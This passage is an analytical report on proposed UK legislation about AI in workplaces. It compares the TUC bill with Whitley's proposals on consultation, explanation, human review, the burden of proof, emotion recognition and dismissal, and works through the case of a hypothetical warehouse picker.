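That is plausible, but the evidence in the government's paper is weak. It cites research by the polling company Gallup, which found that business units in the top half for employee engagement had more than double the chance of success of those in the bottom half. This is a correlation, and success may make staff more engaged. The research also concerns engagement in general, so it doesn't show what happens when the law forces a reluctant employer to consult.

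The hardest objection concerns software that changes continually. Redundancy consultation deals with a single event, whereas employers often introduce monitoring through pilots, updates and gradual extensions. Managers and union reps could not keep up with consultation on every update, but if it were required only at the first launch, a firm could consult on a harmless tool and later use it to discipline workers.

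The TUC's yearly cycle is workable but could leave workers waiting months to discuss an important change. A duty to consult again after any significant change, which the government's paper also suggests, would work better if the law defined "significant". The obvious test is whether the employer has started using the software for a new kind of decision, such as discipline or pay. The warehouse firm could then fix a fault in its scoring software without consulting anyone, but would have to consult before using the scores to dismiss people.

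Any of the options would add to rules that employers already find hard to follow. Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026), lawyers at Morrison Foerster, ask in *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces* whether the proposals would bring clarity or simply add complexity for businesses.

The government does not appear to have published its response by early December 2026. On 3 December, Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, still described the matter as under consideration. In November, TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh arm, published a report after a workshop with 20 union reps and called for workers to no longer be excluded from discussions about AI, according to Shipton (2026), in *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*.

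## Explanation, human review and protection from unfair decisions

Consultation takes place before launch and deals with the workforce as a group, so it does little for someone who has already lost a shift, a bonus or a job because of a score. Both bills therefore include rights for individuals, but these rights differ more than the bills' common origin would suggest.

| | Rights and exemptions |
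|---|---|
| In both | Human review of high-risk decisions; a reversed burden of proof in discrimination claims; a right to disconnect outside working hours |
| Only in Whitley's speech | Human contact when an employer makes a high-risk decision; a right not to suffer from inaccurate data; a statement in law that discriminatory data processing is always unlawful; published equality audits; statutory guidance on privacy at work |
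| Only in the TUC bill | Personal explanations; a ban on detrimental emotion recognition; automatic unfair dismissal for unfair reliance on AI; a defence for employers that audited a system they did not build; regulatory sandboxes; a power to exempt firms with fewer than ten employees |

At least four of the five proposals that appear in Whitley's speech but not in the TUC bill were TUC demands, so the TUC left out or replaced parts of its own manifesto. The most serious loss is the right not to suffer from inaccurate data. In one example from the bill's explanatory notes, an employee receives a final written warning because an absence system fails to process a doctor's note. According to Hansard, Whitley would have let her bring a claim for the harm itself to an employment tribunal. Under the TUC bill, she could require her employer to have a person reconsider the warning. If that person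 followed the procedure and still got it wrong, she would probably have no claim over the inaccurate data unless the firm went on to dismiss her.

The other omissions matter less to workers. The TUC bill gives them no right to human contact while an employer is making a decision, but the person who reviews the decision afterwards must be able to discuss it. The WAIRA covers equality risks, and the employer must share it with staff but need not publish it. Data protection law already requires employers to process data lawfully and fairly, so a statement about discriminatory processing would mainly have spared workers from having to argue that such processing breaks that law.

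### Explanation and human review

When AI made a high-risk decision, Whitley wanted the people affected to be able to have a person review it, a right he called "universal and comprehensive". The TUC's version has deadlines and exceptions, but it also covers decisions that AI only supported.

Workers, employees and jobseekers could request an explanation and a human review when a high-risk decision harms them or might reasonably be expected to. They would have three months from the day they learn of the decision to ask in writing for an explanation, and six months to ask for a review. The employer would have 28 days to respond to either request. Allen and Masters require the explanation to be free, written, easy to understand and specific to the person. The reviewer would need suitable training and the power to change the decision. If the employer hasn't nominated a reviewer, its most senior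 person would have to do the review, which should encourage large companies to nominate someone.

A worker would do well to ask for the explanation first, because the right to one lapses once the employer has reconsidered the decision.

Employers could refuse vexatious or excessive requests, some repeat requests, and requests for explanations that are not "reasonably practicable" to give. In the notes, a call-centre worker who thinks the software always gives her difficult customers is entitled to an explanation, but a man who never saw an advert for nursing jobs is not, because the software chose the advert's audience from more than a million people and the employer can't practicably find out why it excluded him.

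This exception helps employers most when their software is hardest to understand. The draft also excuses employers from human review if it is not reasonably practicable "to provide an explanation". Read literally, this means an employer that couldn't explain its software wouldn't have to let a person reconsider the result, even though that is when a worker most needs human review. The wording looks like a copying error from the previous clause.

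If an employer ignored a request, the worker would have six months to complain to a tribunal, and the employer would have to prove that it had complied. The remedies match those for a missing WAIRA, including the blank "£xx" limit on compensation. An award could include compensation for injury to feelings, and the employer would have up to a year to follow the tribunal's recommendations. One recommendation suggested in the notes is that the employer stop using a system whose main parameters it can't explain.

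The draft is inconsistent about the maximum extra award for ignoring a recommendation. One clause ties the maximum to the penalties in the Data Protection Act 2018, and another leaves it blank.

### The reversed burden of proof and the audit defence

Under section 136 of the Equality Act 2010, a worker must first prove facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination took place. Only then does the employer have to prove that it didn't. The TUC bill removes the first stage for claims about AI, which would go like this:

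1. The worker alleges that the employer discriminated by relying on an AI system.
2. The employer must prove that neither it nor the system discriminated. If it succeeds, the claim fails.
3. If it can't prove this, it can turn to the audit defence. It must show that it did not create or modify the system, that it audited the system for discrimination before using it for high-risk decisions, and that it had safeguards in place afterwards. Those safeguards must include monitored steps to stop staff using the system in a discriminatory way.
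4. If the employer can't show all of this, the tribunal must find that it discriminated.

The second step is harsh on employers because a bare allegation would require a firm to prove a negative about software it may have bought from someone else and can't inspect. The TUC's answer to that problem is the audit defence, which it also calls a "strong incentive" for employers to carry out audits.

The defence would not be easy to use. The audit would have to cover each stage of the system's development, including the data used to train it. The tribunal would consider whether the employer had followed official guidance and technical standards, and whether an approved body had certified the system. In one example from the notes, a manager uses an AI tool's output as one of five factors in deciding to dismiss a junior employee. The employer had audited the tool and told managers to record their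 reasons, but nobody checked those records, so the defence fails.

The defence would also be unavailable to a company that built its own system. Whitley mentioned Amazon's tool for sifting CVs, which had learned to downgrade applications from women. Amazon could not have used the defence because it had developed the tool itself.

### What the bill concedes to employers

Even so, the audit defence is a large concession, because workers who may have suffered real discrimination can still lose their claims. In another example from the notes, a woman says that software frequently puts her on inferior projects because of her sex. Her employer can't explain why this happens, but she loses because it audited the software before use and checks its effects every year. In a similar example, software recommends paying a woman less than a man, and she also loses.

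The TUC bill could leave some workers worse off. Employers currently "remain responsible for outcomes produced by automated systems", according to the UK government, and the Equality Act has no special defence for software that an employer bought and audited. A worker with strong statistical evidence might win under the existing law but lose under the bill, because the bill's defence would apply however good her evidence was. The bill would help most in claims against employers that did no audit.

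A claimant might have nobody to sue other than the employer. The bill protects individual employees from liability if they relied on the AI to any extent, on the grounds that the employer is better placed to prevent discrimination. A recruitment website acting as the employer's agent could be liable. For other firms in the supply chain, the bill provides only that the employer's successful defence doesn't rule out a claim against them, which falls short of the liability the manifesto demanded.

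The bill makes two smaller concessions. Ministers could exempt the smallest firms from providing explanations and human reviews, but not from the reversed burden of proof. The bill also allows regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials of new AI systems in which parts of the law don't apply. The TUC includes them to show that its bill would not inhibit innovation. But a sandbox could include tests in real workplaces, and the developer and an approved body would set its terms. The clause gives affected workers no say over which of their rights are suspended.

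### Emotion recognition and dismissal

Whitley told the Commons about disabled job applicants who felt an AI had discriminated against them because of their voices and facial expressions. The provisions he listed did not directly cover such software, but the TUC bill does. It defines emotion recognition technology as AI that infers people's attention, emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images. The notes give the examples of using someone's expression and body language to judge whether they are likely to be committing fraud, and checking whether staff are paying attention to online training.

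The TUC considers emotion recognition technology highly intrusive and doubts its accuracy. The TUC's ban covers only high-risk decisions that harm someone or might reasonably be expected to, so an employer could still use the technology to offer a tired driver a break. Software that infers a worker's mood from the wording of emails would probably fall outside the ban, because text alone isn't biometric data.

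The bill would also make a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it was "unfair reliance on high-risk decision-making". This protection would start on an employee's first day, and the employer would have to show that its decision-making was fair. The draft doesn't define "unfair reliance", but it would require tribunals to examine whether the employer complied with the rules on risk assessment, direct consultation, the register, explanations, human review and emotion recognition.

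The wording could cause trouble because employers dismiss people for misconduct or poor performance, and few would give "reliance on AI" as their reason. The notes give the example of an employer who dismisses someone for repeated misconduct after three warnings from an AI tool, without first providing the human review the employee had asked for. The notes treat this as automatically unfair, but a tribunal might decide that the main reason was the alleged misconduct, in which case the new protection wouldn't apply. Parliament could avoid this by making a dismissal unfair whenever unfair reliance on AI contributed to it.

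### Why an AI bill includes a right to disconnect

The TUC's right to disconnect is an odd fit for the bill because it applies whether or not an employer uses AI. Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* says the bill "tackles only high-risk and prohibited uses of AI systems", a description that does not cover this right. The TUC included it on the grounds that AI can intensify work. That is a fair concern about software that sets tasks and deadlines and records when staff were last active, but a manager who emails staff at midnight causes the same problem without AI. Including the right would also give employers who dislike it another reason to oppose the whole bill.

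Under the TUC's clause, an employer could not require employees to read or answer work messages, or do any other work, outside their normal hours. The clause makes exceptions for a "genuine economic or functional emergency" and for different arrangements set by a collective or workforce agreement. The notes also mention employees who have "signed an opt out", but the clause contains no individual opt-out. If it did, an employer could put one in every new contract.

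An employee would have six months to complain to a tribunal, which could award no more than a day's pay for each day of the breach. Some employers might accept that cost to contact staff in the evening. Employees who ignore messages outside working hours would have stronger protection, because dismissing them for it would be automatically unfair from their first day in the job.

### The warehouse dismisses a picker

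Suppose the warehouse firm bought its scoring software to allot shifts and began using it on 1 September. On 1 December the firm dismisses a picker because of a low score. She has worked there for eight months, usually picking bulky goods, and has arthritis severe enough to count as a disability. A manager approved the dismissal after glancing at the score.

The TUC bill would give her these options:

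| What she could do | Her deadline | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for interim relief | 8 December | If her dismissal claim looks likely to succeed, the tribunal could have the firm take her back or keep paying her until the hearing |
| Ask for an explanation | About 1 March | A written answer within 28 days |
| Ask for a human review | About 1 June | A decision within 28 days, which could reverse the dismissal |
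| Complain that the firm refused either request | Six months from the refusal or missed deadline | A declaration, compensation of up to "£xx" and a recommendation |
| Claim automatic unfair dismissal | The general tribunal time limit | Compensation under ordinary dismissal law and a recommendation |
| Claim disability discrimination | The general tribunal time limit | Uncapped compensation and a recommendation |

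The blank caps matter less here than for consultation, because the two largest claims would use existing rules on compensation. The deadline for interim relief is a bigger problem. Under existing law, a dismissed worker has seven days after dismissal to apply, but the firm would have 28 days to explain her score. She might have to convince a tribunal that her claim was likely to succeed before she knew how the software had judged her.

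Her discrimination claim would be strong. The firm would have to prove that a score based on items collected per hour did not discriminate against her. It couldn't use the audit defence, which excludes uses that an employer did not envisage when it acquired the system. If the firm claimed it had always planned to use the scores for dismissals, she could point to its first WAIRA, which should have listed the kinds of decision it proposed to make.

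### What the law gives her in 2026

Without the TUC bill, the picker could not bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, which requires two years' service. From 1 January 2027 the requirement falls to six months, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights*, so she could have claimed if she had been dismissed a month later. The limit on compensation ends the same day. Brightmine's *Unfair dismissal compensation cap is removed* gives the 2026 limit as £123,543 or 52 weeks' pay, whichever is lower. These changes will narrow the gap between existing law and the TUC bill, although only the bill would cover new employees dismissed because of AI.

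She could bring a disability discrimination claim, which has no minimum period of service. Compensation for discrimination is already unlimited, as Reed Smith's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) notes. She would first have to prove facts suggesting discrimination, and if she knew that the score counted items per hour, she could start with that. Someone scored by an unknown formula would find this much harder.

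The time limit for most tribunal claims has also moved towards the TUC's proposals. It was due to rise from three months to six for acts on or after 1 October 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Employment tribunal time limits to double from October 2026* (2026). If the change took effect on schedule, she would have until the end of May 2027.

Her position under data protection law depends on the manager's glance at the score. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Like Article 22, they cover only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If the manager's approval was a formality, her dismissal qualifies and the firm must:

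- give her information about the decision;
- let her make representations about it;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest it.

In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the data protection regulator, the ICO, asks for much the same kind of reviewer as the TUC bill, with suitable training and the authority to change the decision. Employers must respond within a month, or three for complex cases. The current rules are better for workers in one respect, because employers must explain a fully automated decision without waiting for a request, and the Act contains no exception for explanations that aren't reasonably practicable.

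But if the manager had properly considered the score along with other evidence, the picker would lose all four safeguards. The TUC bill would still give her an explanation and a review, because it covers decisions that AI only supports. She also can't take a breach of the data protection rules to an employment tribunal. Since 19 June 2026 she has had a right to complain directly to the firm, according to Littler's *Key Provisions of Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, though the firm may disagree with her.

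The 2025 Act also moved the law away from what the TUC wanted. Article 22 generally prohibited significant decisions made without human involvement, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules allow most such decisions with safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. Public Law Project, a campaigning charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the change removed people's existing right not to have computers alone make significant decisions about their lives.

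The technology industry took the opposite view. The trade association techUK backed the reforms in its *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, arguing that they would help organisations automate low-risk tasks such as personalising services and speeding up logins. That is a weak argument for changing the rules on dismissal, because the old restrictions applied only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which a faster login doesn't have. Employers may now use more automation in personnel decisions, and Littler, an employment law firm, suggests that they consider doing so.

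Some employers may already be making fully automated decisions without realising that these rules apply. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* found that many employers using automated recruitment were likely to be relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. What counts as meaningful may become clearer, because the 2025 Act lets ministers define it in regulations and the ICO must prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) expected the code later in 2026.
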